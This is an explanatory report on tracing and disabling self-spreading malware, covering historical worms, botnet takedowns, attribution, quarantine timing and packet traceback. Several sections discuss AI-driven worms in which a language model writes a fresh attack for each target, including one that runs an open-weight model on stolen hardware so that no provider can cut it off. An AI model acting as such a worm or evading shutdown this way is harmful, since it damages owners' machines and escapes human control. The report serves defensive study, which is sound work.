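# Tracing and shutting down AI-driven worms and malicious software delivered by AI agents

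## What it takes to trace a malicious program and switch it off

Malicious software, or malware, is any program that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. Some malware spreads from machine to machine by itself. Since the first large outbreak in 1988, responders have had to find out where the program came from and stop it on every machine it has reached.

Investigators often manage to trace a malicious program or switch it off, but not both. On 31 August 2026, police forces in several countries and the security company CrowdStrike cut the operator of Sality, a program in circulation since 2003, off from more than 15,000 infected machines. According to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, the authorities announced no arrests and have not publicly identified the operator. Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and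 video recorders in 2016, and its three creators pleaded guilty in December 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. By then, one of them had posted the source code on a criminal forum, and other criminals were running their own variants. Criminals still use Mirai variants, which were at the core of a 24% rise in botnet control servers in the second half of 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026), a bulletin that passes on figures from two security firms.

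Stopping a malicious program and finding out who is behind it are separate tasks because they require different evidence. To stop a program, defenders need to know how it works, including which flaw it uses to get in and which addresses it contacts. They can usually work this out from a sample, since every infected machine holds a copy of the program. But an infected machine may hold no trace of who wrote or released it. Arresting one operator also does little to stop the program once other people have the code.

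### Worms, botnets and AI agents

A worm is a program that needs nobody's help to spread, because each copy finds other computers and installs itself there. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the research institute GovAI, uses the term a little more broadly to include early email programs that needed somebody to open an attachment. A worm in the narrow sense gets into a computer through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware. The code that takes advantage of the flaw is an exploit, the update that repairs it is a patch, and the part of the worm that does the intended harm, such as encrypting files, is the payload.

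A botnet is a set of infected machines that take orders from the same operator, generally without their owners' knowledge. The orders travel over a command channel, often called command and control. In the simplest design, every machine contacts one central server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, such as Sality, the machines pass orders among themselves, so there is no central server to seize. Some worms build botnets, as Mirai did while spreading by itself, but a worm can also run with no operator, and many botnets grow because people are tricked into downloading malware.

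An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on computers over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by this ability to act and directly affect connected systems. An agent's model can be hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an account that the provider can close. An open-weight model has files that anyone can download, run and alter. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill, and nobody can recall them after release.

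In an AI-driven worm, a language model chooses and writes the attack for each target. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one in a sealed laboratory network and described it in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Such a worm needs hardware for inference (running a trained model to get its output), and much about shutting it down depends on whose hardware it uses.

### Three levels of tracing

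Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, distinguishes three answers to the question of who carried out an attack: the machine it came from, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's invented example, an attacker in Greece breaks into an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas and uses it to attack a US military computer in San Francisco. The attacker is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose leader is a close friend of a senior officer in Russia's security service.

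Traceback means following traffic back to the machine that sent it, one link at a time. For example, records on a computer in San Francisco show the internet address of a computer in Arkansas that sent it traffic. Public registers show which internet provider holds that address, and a subpoena may get the subscriber's name from the provider. Investigators then use a search warrant to examine the Arkansas computer, where they might find malware that regularly contacts an address in Greece. They then repeat the process from that address.

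Any of these links can fail. Providers may only briefly keep records of which customer had which address, and some put many customers behind one shared address. Anonymity networks such as Tor route traffic through a series of relays. The next computer may be in a country whose authorities refuse to help. Besides the logs, investigators can draw on decoy machines that record what an intruder does (honeypots) and sensors that an intelligence service has placed in advance on networks it expects an adversary to use.

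A worm makes this level harder because the machine that infected yours is usually another victim. Investigators have to trace the infection back through every generation of copies to reach the first infected machine, called patient zero, and one missing log can stop them. Even that machine may belong to a bystander.

Identifying the person behind a machine takes a different kind of evidence. An account often provides the link, because the company that runs it usually has a name, a location and a payment card on file. But someone may have stolen the login, and forensic work on the computers can't establish who was typing. Lin's investigators make progress by combining weak clues. Mostly Chinese hackers have used that type of malware, and eight days before the attack, a man asked about the targeted facility on a private forum that an intelligence agency had infiltrated. Keystroke timing can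 identify an individual, but only if a database already links that typing pattern to a name.

Technical evidence may hardly matter in identifying the sponsor. One could make a case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and Lin thinks that, without an international agreement on which connection counts, choosing among them is a policy and political judgment. Attribution usually means naming the person, group or state behind an attack, which covers the second and third levels. A government can therefore identify the right machine and still get the attribution wrong.

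Investigators don't have to work through the levels in order, and they can be surer of a sponsor than of any single member of the group, as Lin's real example shows. In 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a group of spies it called APT1. At the machine level, it had large volumes of intrusion traffic from address blocks belonging to Shanghai providers, and remote-access sessions that mostly used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. At the level of persons, it found online identities, several of them through email addresses in domain registrations, but could not be sure of real names. It still named a sponsor with high confidence, Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, because the unit's location, mission and resources matched the group's. It conceded that some other well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers might have been operating just outside the unit's gates.

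How far a malicious program must be traced depends on the purpose. Patching a vulnerability requires no tracing, and cleaning a computer requires only knowing which computer is infected. An arrest requires identifying a person, and sanctions against a government require tracing the program to that government.

### Where an off switch can act

"Off switch" here means any step that stops a malicious program on many machines at once, whether the program's author built it in or someone imposed it from outside. An off switch can be in any of six places.

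The rarest way to switch off a malicious program is through a kill switch in its own code. Halstead and Righetti report that WannaCry, the 2017 worm that encrypted files around the world, contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours. Defenders can't count on other malware authors making the same mistake.

Far more often, defenders go for the command channel. The standard tool is a sinkhole, a server they run and make infected machines connect to instead of the operator's. They have to cut off every channel, because a single surviving one lets the operator rebuild. Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, had four, and CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes striking all of them at once. Where malware contacts a long series of domain names, the work can take years. In one such operation, Shadowserver, a non-profit that runs sinkholes, counts more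 than 2.4 million names blocked or seized.

A third switch is deleting the program from the infected machine. A fourth is restricting the network: an internet provider can block certain traffic, or a company can divide its network into segments so that an infection in one office can't reach the next. A fifth is patching the flaws that the worm exploits. Guan and colleagues point out that every worm so far has carried a fixed set of exploits, so patching the flaws they target has been enough to interrupt it. Patching is considerably less effective against an AI-driven worm that writes a new attack for each target, though each patch still closes one way in.

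The last is a service the program depends on. TechRadar reported that one of Glassworm's channels ran through the titles of Google Calendar events, so Google could act against it. Malware that queries a hosted model has the same weakness, because the provider can close the account. If the worm carries an open-weight model and runs it on stolen hardware, there is no account to close. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that such a worm may keep going after its author or its first server is gone, but that segmentation, isolating individual machines, patching and revoking stolen passwords still block its paths. Somebody has to apply these measures on each network separately, which is slow.

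### Isolation and removal

News reports of a "dismantled" botnet can mean either isolation, which cuts infected machines off from the botnet's operator but leaves the malicious program on them, or removal, which deletes the program.

Sality was isolated, but not removed from the infected machines. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) says that the operator can no longer send anything to those machines, but that the malware already on them "remains active and should be removed". This matters more than usual because Sality attaches itself to program files and spreads through shared folders and USB drives without any effort from the operator, so cutting off the operator may not stop it from spreading. CrowdStrike settled for isolation because most of the infected machines sit behind firewalls or similar equipment. It could not contact them directly and had to wait for them to contact its sinkholes.

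The most recent removal is of Gootloader, which criminals used to break into computers and then sell the access to ransomware gangs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), investigators with court authorisation removed it from over 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites, and seized the US domain names that delivered and controlled it. The announcement says Gootloader has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. For infected systems other than those servers, it describes identifying them, notifying victims and helping with cleanup, which is slower and depends on the owner acting.

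### Who can act

No single body can throw all six switches, and each leaves something behind.

| Where the switch acts | Who can usually throw it | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the program | Whoever finds it, often a researcher | The program, and the risk of a new version without the switch |
| Command channel | Domain registries, hosting companies, police with a court order | The program, which may still spread if it needs no orders |
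| Infected machine | The owner, or police with a court's permission | The flaw, unless someone patches it as well |
| Network between machines | Internet providers, a company's own network staff | The program and the flaw |
| The flaw | The software maker writes the patch and the owner installs it | The program on machines it has already infected |
| A service it depends on | The company that runs the service | The program, which may turn to another service |

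A domain registry keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com, so it can delete a name or point it at a sinkhole. Courts are involved because in many countries it is an offence to change a stranger's computer without permission, even to clean it. Response teams, known as CERTs or CSIRTs, coordinate incident handling for a country or a company. They have the contacts to do this but can seldom compel anyone to act.

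The Sality operation shows how the work can be divided. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, American agencies seized domains in the United States, authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domains in Europe, and CrowdStrike, a private company, carried out the sinkholing. The Shadowserver Foundation then took over work with the victims.

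A sinkhole records the internet addresses of infected machines but doesn't identify their owners. Shadowserver passes the addresses to internet providers, which know which customer each one belongs to, or to national response teams, which know whom to ask. Its reports don't oblige anyone to clean a machine. In its review of 2024, Shadowserver said it sent free daily reports to more than 9,000 organisations and helped police and national teams notify millions of victims a day. It also handles data that police find on seized systems. After the FBI deleted the Qakbot malware from victims' computers in August 2023, Shadowserver issued a special report drawn from the criminals' own database of past infections.

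### How fast a response has to be

All these bodies take time, and a worm keeps growing meanwhile. Suppose it holds *n* machines when somebody notices it, and that it doubles every *d* days (its doubling time). A response that takes *T* days then meets

*n* × 2^(*T*/*d*)

machines. Take 100 machines and a three-day response, which would be quick for anything that involves a court. With a doubling time of three days the worm doubles once and the responders face 200 machines. If it doubles every twelve hours it does so six times in those three days, and they face 6,400. Cutting the response to one day brings the second figure down to 400.

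The number of infected machines matters more for some shutdown methods than for others. A sinkhole or a closed account works about as well on 6,400 machines as on 200, but cleaning 6,400 machines one by one takes 32 times as much work as cleaning 200.

There is a similar sum for cleaning while the worm is still spreading. In one day it multiplies its machines by 2^(1/*d*), so to end the day where they began defenders must clean a share of

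1 − 2^(−1/*d*)

of all infected machines, every day. For a doubling time of three days that is about 21%: 100 machines become 126, and cleaning 26 of them gets back to 100. For twelve hours it is 75%, since 100 become 400. If cleaning goes on around the clock, the average infection has to last no longer than about 1.44 doubling times, which comes to a little over four days in the slow case and about 17 hours in the fast one. A notice that travels from a sinkhole through a relay and a provider to a householder might do its work in four days. It is hard to see it doing so in 17 hours.

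The formula overstates growth once a worm begins to run out of targets. In the 33-machine network of Guan and colleagues, no doubling time could have produced a thirty-fourth infection. If *N* machines are open to attack and the worm picks among them at random, the usual correction is

*N* / (1 + (*N*/*n* − 1) × 2^(−*T*/*d*)).

With 10,000 vulnerable machines, the slow worm still reaches 198 after three days, so the simple formula is accurate enough for it. The fast worm reaches about 3,900 rather than the 6,400 that the formula gives. Patches and network segments also lengthen the doubling time, and a new exploit can suddenly shorten it.

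But a machine that someone cleans without patching can be infected again. In the same model, if defenders clean machines at half the rate needed to hold an early outbreak steady, the worm settles at half of all vulnerable machines and stays there as long as that rate continues. Patching removes machines from the pool of targets for good, but many household devices will never get a patch, because the maker has stopped supporting them and the owner can't repair the built-in software. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, from Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, tracked Aisuru, a Mirai descendant that lost most of its control servers to a police operation in March 2026. Within four months, the number of reported servers had more than doubled from its level before the operation. The count comes from a public database that relies on volunteers' reports, so Censys treats it as a sign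 of the trend rather than a measurement.

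## The first internet worms and the first tracing methods, 1988 to 2005

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm started spreading through the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, mainly at universities and research centres. Volunteers cleared it from most sites within two days, and *The New York Times* named its author the day after that, following a call from a friend of his. The worms of 2001 to 2004 spread through a much larger network, one of them in minutes, and no similar call identified their authors. Researchers therefore looked for ways to stop and trace a worm from network traffic alone.

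### Stopping the Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the 1988 worm that bears his name. It attacked two makes of computer running a version of the Unix operating system. It got in through flaws in the mail delivery program and in "finger", a program that answered queries about a computer's users. It also guessed passwords and exploited settings that let users of one computer log in to another without a password.

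People noticed the worm because it overloaded computers. On reaching a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris feared that administrators would set their machines to falsely answer yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal. He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine, and copies piled up until computers slowed severely or crashed.

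By early the next morning, groups at the University of California, Berkeley, and at MIT had captured copies of the worm. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reconstructs what followed hour by hour from mail and public postings. Just before 6 a.m., Berkeley sent out its first remedy, which included a fix for the flaw in the mail program and advice to rename the compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software. The worm had to compile part of itself on each new victim. That evening, researchers at Purdue University found that creating a directory with the same name as a file the worm used also protected a machine. Renaming the compiler and creating the directory both blocked steps the worm took after getting in, so they worked even against entry routes that nobody yet understood.

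On Thursday afternoon, machines at Purdue that had the mail fix caught the worm again, because it was also coming in through the finger service. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked this out at about eight that morning and mailed a colleague, who didn't read the message until the crisis had passed. Two people at Purdue found the same flaw that evening, but a mail error stopped their explanation from leaving the university. A group at MIT found it independently at about the same time, after seeing the worm run under a user name that only finger used.

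The response to the worm caused much of this duplication. Many sites had unplugged their computers, and at 11:30 a.m. on Thursday the Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the military network and the main research network. Disconnecting protected a site, but the fixes traveled over the same network as the worm. A warning that Spafford forwarded at 8:18 a.m. reached the University of Maryland at nine that night.

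*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes how the MIT group analyzed the worm. Two students copied it from the memory of an infected machine and decoded the text hidden inside. The group then divided the program into routines and translated each from machine code into readable source code, while others watched a live copy on two isolated workstations. The program contained the address of a Berkeley computer and a routine for sending messages to it, which looked like a command channel. A graduate student searched hundreds of megabytes of recorded packet headers and found no unusual traffic to that address. The routine contained a mistake and had never sent anything.

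By Friday morning, both groups had the whole program in readable form. It contained no instructions to damage files, but Spafford found no mechanism in it for halting its spread, so administrators had to clear it machine by machine. The first worms, which researchers at Xerox had built about ten years earlier to do useful work on idle office computers, could be shut down remotely. When one ran out of control overnight and crashed machines around the building, John Shoch and Jon Hupp sent out a special packet that ordered every copy to stop.

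Restarting a computer killed the copies running on it but did not fix the flaws the worm exploited. At MIT's statistics centre, staff spent Thursday morning removing the worm while their machines kept reinfecting one another. Most sites were clear by Friday evening, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Stray copies kept attacking other machines until early December.

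The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is based on very weak evidence. Eichin and Rochlis admit that it was a pure guess at MIT that the worm had infected a tenth of the university's 2,000 machines. Reporters then applied the same share to the whole internet. GAO notes that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines, and that a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections.

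### How investigators found Morris

Investigators were far more certain that Morris wrote the worm than they were about which machine he released it from. Gene Myers of the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, searched Cornell's mail logs and found that someone had begun testing the mail attack on 19 October, then launched or tested the finished worm at 5:01:59 p.m. on 2 November and infected a second Cornell machine two minutes later. Others believed that the worm had started at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, on a public computer that Morris had reached by remote login. The logs that might have settled where it started were missing. The MIT computer sent its logs to another machine, which was down that night, and its own login record had lost everything before Thursday, 3 November, perhaps because somebody deleted it.

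The appeals court accepted that Morris released the worm from MIT and said he had chosen the university to disguise where the worm came from. Accounts still differ on the release time. Cornell's internal inquiry put it shortly after 7:26 p.m., while the FBI's *The Morris Worm*, written for the thirtieth anniversary, puts it at around 8:30.

Morris's friends led reporters to him. When he saw how fast the worm was spreading, he contacted two of them. Andy Sudduth at Harvard posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with three steps for stopping the worm. The advice was sound, but the message sat in a jammed relay for 20 hours. Its header still carried the numeric address of a Harvard machine, which a network manager at MIT noticed. The other friend called *The New York Times* anonymously to say that the worm's author had meant no harm. In a later call he let slip the author's initials, RTM,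 which the newspaper used to identify Morris.

Investigators had plenty of evidence once they had Morris's name, but on 3 November nobody knew whose account to search. Federal officials told Spafford that they had Cornell records of early versions of the worm running on campus machines, and copies of the code from Morris's account. FBI agents decrypted more of his files. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, reports that the university's commission used account files, telephone records and interviews to conclude that he had worked alone. The commission also found an email, sent a week before the release, in which a friend at Harvard asked for news of "the brilliant project".

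In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that the law required prosecutors to prove he meant to cause a loss. The court held that they had to prove only that he meant to get into the computers without authorisation. Under that reading, the author of a worm could be convicted even if the damage was accidental or the worm was released with good intentions.

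### The first response team

On 8 November, officials and researchers met near Washington to review what had happened. They concluded that informal contacts among Unix experts had stopped the worm, with little help from any official body. Users who spotted it hadn't known whom to tell. At Los Alamos, a national laboratory with no Unix expert on site, staff received conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which to trust. The participants recommended a permanent centre for such emergencies.

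DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. GAO dates this to mid-November, but Spafford says DARPA acted after a separate break-in on 29 November, which led the authorities to cut the military network off again. CERT began with a staff of five and could call on more than 100 specialists. It could recommend measures but not order them.

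Response teams could only pass on patches that somebody had already written. More than a month after the worm, GAO heard that several manufacturers had still not supplied fixes for the two flaws. One said it sold several kinds of machine, each with several versions of the operating system, so it had to write and test about 12 patches for a single fix. It also didn't know who some of its customers were, because they had bought through contractors. Even when a patch reached a site, it could go uninstalled because the person in charge was a researcher who looked after the computers part-time.

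### Code Red and Slammer

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 servers in 14 hours, adding 2,000 a minute at its peak. It attacked a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software, for which Microsoft had released a patch a month before. Most of the affected servers still took another sixteen days to get the patch, and thousands did not have it six weeks later. Moore, Shannon and colleagues reported these figures in *Internet Quarantine*. They had watched the outbreak by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses. Because no computers used those addresses, almost anything sent to them came from a machine trying addresses at random.

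Code Red ran on a monthly timer. It spread from the 1st to the 19th, then flooded a fixed address belonging to the White House website, and later went dormant. The White House moved the site to another address. Because the worm was stored only in memory, a restart removed it, but an unpatched server could be infected again once the next month's spreading began.

Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, spread faster than defenders could respond, although a patch had been available for six months. The worm fitted into a single packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reported a doubling time of about 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. Its traffic put thousands of Bank of America cash machines out of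 service. Network operators could filter it easily because it used a port that carried little legitimate traffic from outside, but by the time they did, it had infected nearly every machine it could.

In *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a discussion on a mailing list for network operators, one contributor said that administrators had completely wiped out the Morris worm, but that Code Red and Slammer had persisted. He added that internet providers generally treated worms as a capacity problem because they could not repair their customers' computers.

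### How fast a quarantine has to work

After Code Red, Moore and colleagues studied how well any system for blocking a worm in the network would have to perform, whatever technology it used. They left out patching as an emergency measure because writing and testing a patch takes days. They simulated a worm like Code Red on a model of the real internet and varied the reaction time, the method of blocking and the share of networks taking part. The reaction time covered everything from detecting the worm to blocking it at every participating network.

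They compared two ways of blocking a worm. Address blacklisting drops all packets from machines known to carry the worm. Content filtering drops any packet that contains a signature, a known piece of the worm. Blacklisting works without a sample of the worm, but the list needs a new entry for every new victim. A content filter needs only one signature if every copy of the worm looks alike, but an AI-driven worm's attacks would vary.

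Early in an outbreak, one lucky infection can put a worm well ahead of its average spread. In 100 simulated outbreaks, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable servers after four hours on average, but more than 80% in the worst few. Moore and colleagues judged defences by the 95th percentile, because a system that copes only with the average outbreak will regularly fail.

With every network taking part, blacklisting could contain Code Red only if each infected server was on everyone's list within about 20 minutes. Content filtering had to be in place everywhere within about two hours. The 20-minute limit is roughly the time an infected server took to find a new victim. Code Red picked addresses at random from 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, and some 360,000 of them belonged to vulnerable servers, so about one attempt in 12,000 hit one. At roughly ten attempts a second, an infected server found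 a victim about every 20 minutes. If every network blocks each infected server sooner than that, each one infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, so by the same reasoning the limit is about 12 seconds.

Moore and colleagues concluded that a defence must react automatically within minutes and block nearly all paths across the internet, and that no realistic deployment would contain some aggressive worms. A rough calculation shows why blocking most paths is not enough. Suppose filters start working after two hours, when an average Code Red outbreak has reached about 400 servers, and block 90% of paths. The worm then spreads at a tenth of its former speed but still reaches about 165,000 servers by the end of the day. If the filters block 99% of paths, it reaches fewer than 800.

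No such system existed, and building one would have meant giving somebody the power to order filters on thousands of independent networks within minutes. A false alarm would have cut off legitimate traffic just as widely. Someone might think of sending another worm instead, since a worm doesn't need anybody's cooperation.

### Welchia, a worm sent after a worm

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread among Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. A week later, somebody released Welchia, also known as Nachi, which used the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer, and then searched for other computers to infect. Its author had set it to remove itself in 2004.

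The idea was older than Welchia. Cheese, a worm of May 2001, closed back doors that an earlier worm had opened on Linux machines. That September, a programmer published the code of Code Green, a worm meant to remove a variant of Code Red and patch the infected machines. Neither spread nearly as widely as Welchia.

Welchia removed Blaster from many computers, and the same contributor to the network operators' list described it as supplanting the older worm. But it did more damage to some networks than Blaster had. Before attacking an address, it sent a ping, a short test message, to check whether a machine was there, and thousands of copies pinging constantly could saturate a network. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September it got into the State Department's network, where the system for checking visa applicants against watch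 lists was unavailable for several hours. It also infected some cash machines, which ran Windows.

Most security specialists rejected the idea of a counter-worm, and better programming would have answered only some of their objections. Limiting Welchia's pings would have reduced the traffic, but a counter-worm has to search for machines about as fast as the worm it is trying to overtake. Administrators often test a patch before installing it because it may break other software, and a hospital or factory may be unable to restart a computer without planning. Welchia installed the patch and restarted computers without administrators' consent. Its patch installer also handled only a few language versions of Windows, so it infected other computers without patching them. The owner of a computer that suddenly restarts also cannot tell that the worm responsible was meant to help.

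Welchia's author was also entering computers without permission, which the court in the Morris case had treated as the offence. Police who delete malware under a court order have permission, and they don't need a program that spreads.

### Forged source addresses

Anyone tracing a worm or an attack through the network has to account for false source addresses. Every packet carries a source address and a destination address, and the sending computer fills in both. Routers, which pass packets from one network to the next, use the destination address to forward each packet. Forwarding normally doesn't depend on the source address, so the sender can put any address there.

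If a packet carries a forged source address, any reply goes to that address instead of the sender. Code Red needed a two-way exchange to infect a server, so its packets had to carry real source addresses. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with more traffic than it can handle, needs no replies and can use forged addresses. A worm that fits in one packet could also use them, although Slammer, which was such a worm, used real ones.

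Internet providers can stop most forgery of source addresses by discarding any packet a customer sends from an address that does not belong to that customer. But this filter protects other networks from the provider's own customers, so the provider gains little by installing it. Without such filters, engineers in the late 1990s traced floods by hand. They found which of a router's incoming links carried the attack, then phoned the operator of the network at the other end and asked for the same check there. Every operator along the path had to cooperate, and tracing could not continue once the flood stopped.

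### Packet marking

*Practical Network Support for IP Traceback* (Savage, Wetherall and colleagues, 2000) proposed that routers record the route in the packets they forward. The victim of a flooding attack receives many packets, so each one needs to carry only a small piece of the route.

1. Each router that receives a packet makes a random choice. With a small probability *p*, it writes its own address into the packet as the start of a link and sets a distance counter to zero.
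2. Otherwise it looks at the counter. A zero means that the router just before it marked the packet, so it adds its own address as the end of the link.
3. Any router that does not start a new mark adds one to the counter.
4. The victim sorts the marks by distance and joins the links into a path, beginning with the nearest router.

A later router can overwrite an earlier mark. The victim therefore sees the mark of a router *d* hops away only if that router marked the packet and none of the *d* − 1 routers after it did, which happens with probability

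*p*(1 − *p*)^(*d* − 1).

Marks from the most distant router are the rarest. To rebuild the whole path, the victim needs at least one mark from every router, and the expected number of packets is roughly

ln(*d*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)^(*d* − 1)).

If each router marks packets with probability *p* = 1/25 and the path has ten routers, the nearest router's mark appears on 4% of packets and the tenth router's on 0.04 × 0.96^9, or about 2.8%. Tracing the path takes about 83 packets, which is the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.3) divided by 0.0277. A path of 25 routers takes about 214. If each router marked half of all packets, the nearer ones would keep overwriting the distant ones' marks, and a ten-router path would take almost 2,400.

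The real figure is higher because a packet has no spare room for two addresses and a counter. Savage and colleagues combined the two addresses of each link into one value, cut it into eight pieces, and put one piece at a time into a 16-bit field that matters only when a network splits a packet. Collecting all the pieces for ten routers takes about 1,300 packets, which a flood delivers in seconds. The victim can also trace the attack after it has ended, without telephoning anyone.

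An attacker can write false marks into packets before sending them. With these settings, about two-thirds of packets cross all ten routers without any router starting a new mark, so the attacker's marks largely survive. Every router on the way still raises the counter, so the attacker can make the path look longer than it is but can't make a false router seem closer to the victim than the first real router.

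The paper became topical almost at once, because floods of traffic had just knocked Yahoo, eBay and other large sites off the internet. A few days later, claffy (2000) forwarded it to network operators in *!white.house, !panacea, new traceback paper from stefan savage*, cautioning that it explored the problem and did not propose a complete system.

Providers never deployed packet marking widely. As with source filtering, they would have had to pay for changes to their own routers that benefited other networks. Reusing the 16-bit field also interfered with packets that networks needed to split. When thousands of machines attacked at once, the victim had to work out which of an enormous number of pieces belonged together. A successful trace led only to the router nearest the attacking computer, and that computer usually belonged to someone whose machine had been taken over for a botnet.

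Worms posed a more basic obstacle because a single packet can carry at most one mark. A flood sends thousands of packets to one victim, but a worm such as Slammer may need only one to infect a machine.

### Keeping a record in the routers

Alex Snoeren and colleagues addressed this in *Hash-Based IP Traceback* (2001) with a system that can trace a single packet. Routers keep a record of each packet instead of modifying it. As a packet passes, the router computes several short numbers, called hashes, from the parts of the packet that do not change along the way and the first few bytes of its content. Each hash gives a position in a large table that starts as all zeros, and the router sets that position to one.

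A victim who wants to trace a packet sends a copy to a tracing service, which queries the nearest routers. Each router computes the same hashes from the copy and checks those positions in its table. If any position holds a zero, the packet did not pass through that router. If they all hold ones, it very probably did, although other packets may have filled those positions by coincidence. When a router finds a match, the service queries that router's neighbours, and so on back towards the source. Someone who doesn't already have the packet can't read anything about the traffic from the table.

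Tracing this precisely requires storage and a quick response from the victim. Snoeren and colleagues estimated that a router would need memory for about 0.5% of the traffic it could carry, or about 375 megabytes a minute for a link of 10 gigabits a second. Once its tables are full, the router has to overwrite them, so the victim must recognise an attack and request a trace within minutes. Hash-based logging also leaves the evidence with the routers on the path, whereas packet marking lets the victim keep it. Providers had no more reason to pay for hash-based logging than for packet marking.

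Both methods trace a packet only as far as the computer that sent it, usually the worm's previous victim. To trace the worm back another step, investigators would need to get the packet that infected that computer from the computer itself, and its owner may not know that anything is wrong. The two methods that researchers published in 2005 instead analyzed the outbreak as a whole.

### Reading the Witty worm's random numbers

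The Witty worm appeared in March 2004 and infected about 12,000 computers in 75 minutes. It exploited a flaw in security products from Internet Security Systems and overwrote random parts of its victims' disks, often leaving little to examine. But it sent packets to random addresses, and some reached a network telescope, a monitored range of unused addresses like the one that had recorded Code Red. According to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker, this telescope covered 0.4% of all valid addresses, so it caught about one packet in 250.

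Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, used that sample to work out most of the rest. Witty chose its targets using a common formula for pseudorandom numbers, which multiplies the current number by one constant, adds another and keeps the last 32 bits of the result. The constants are in the worm's code, so anyone who has the code and knows one number in the sequence can calculate every number that follows.

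For each packet, the worm drew four 32-bit numbers. It formed the target's address from the first 16 bits of two of them and used the others for the port and the packet's size. A packet captured by the telescope therefore revealed the first half of one number, and the researchers could try all 65,536 possibilities for the second half and keep the one that produced the rest of the address and the port. This gave them the infected machine's exact place in the sequence, so they could list the packets it had sent to addresses outside the telescope.

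This let them tell when each victim had last booted, to within a second, because the worm restarted its sequence from time to time using the computer's clock, which counts from when the machine was last switched on. They could also work out how many disks each victim had. More usefully for tracing, they could look up which infected machine had sent a packet to a given victim just before that victim started sending its own. Repeating this for one victim after another gave a family tree of the infection.

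The machine at the root of the outbreak sent packets that did not fit the worm's number sequence, which meant that it was running a different program. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the attacker had used this machine to release the worm. They also found that the attacker had specifically targeted computers on a US military base. The choice of target is a valuable clue to the attacker's identity but does not establish it, and police have never announced an arrest.

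The reconstruction depended on several choices by the worm's author. Witty generated random numbers with a predictable formula, whose constants the researchers could read in a sample of the worm. It picked targets across the whole internet, so some packets reached the telescope, and those packets carried their real source addresses. If the worm had used a cryptographic random-number generator, the researchers would have had nothing to calculate from. A worm that worked through a list of known targets might never have sent packets to the unused addresses that the telescope monitored. The method needed only one well-placed telescope and did not require providers to change their routers.

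### Walking backwards through connection logs

*Worm Origin Identification Using Random Moonwalks* (2005), by Xie, Sekar and colleagues, describes a method that requires a record of which computers contacted which, and when. It doesn't require knowledge of the worm's code or a mistake by the worm's author. The method looks for both the first infected machine and the earliest connections that carried the infection, since those show how the worm got past a network's defences.

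The program first picks a random connection from the log. Suppose it picks one that computer C made to computer D at noon. The program looks for connections that reached C shortly before noon, picks one at random, such as one from B, and then looks for connections that reached B shortly before that. It continues until it finds no earlier connection or has taken a set number of steps. After repeating this process thousands of times, the program counts how often each connection came up.

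An outbreak branches like a tree from one origin, so walks back from almost anywhere in it tend to pass through the same few early connections. Suppose one computer infects two others, each of those infects two more, and each of these infects another two, for a total of 14 infecting connections. If the log contained nothing else, 1,000 walks would pass through each of the first two connections about 500 times, each of the next four about 214 times, and each of the last eight about 71 times. The connections that the walks pass through most often therefore point to the origin.

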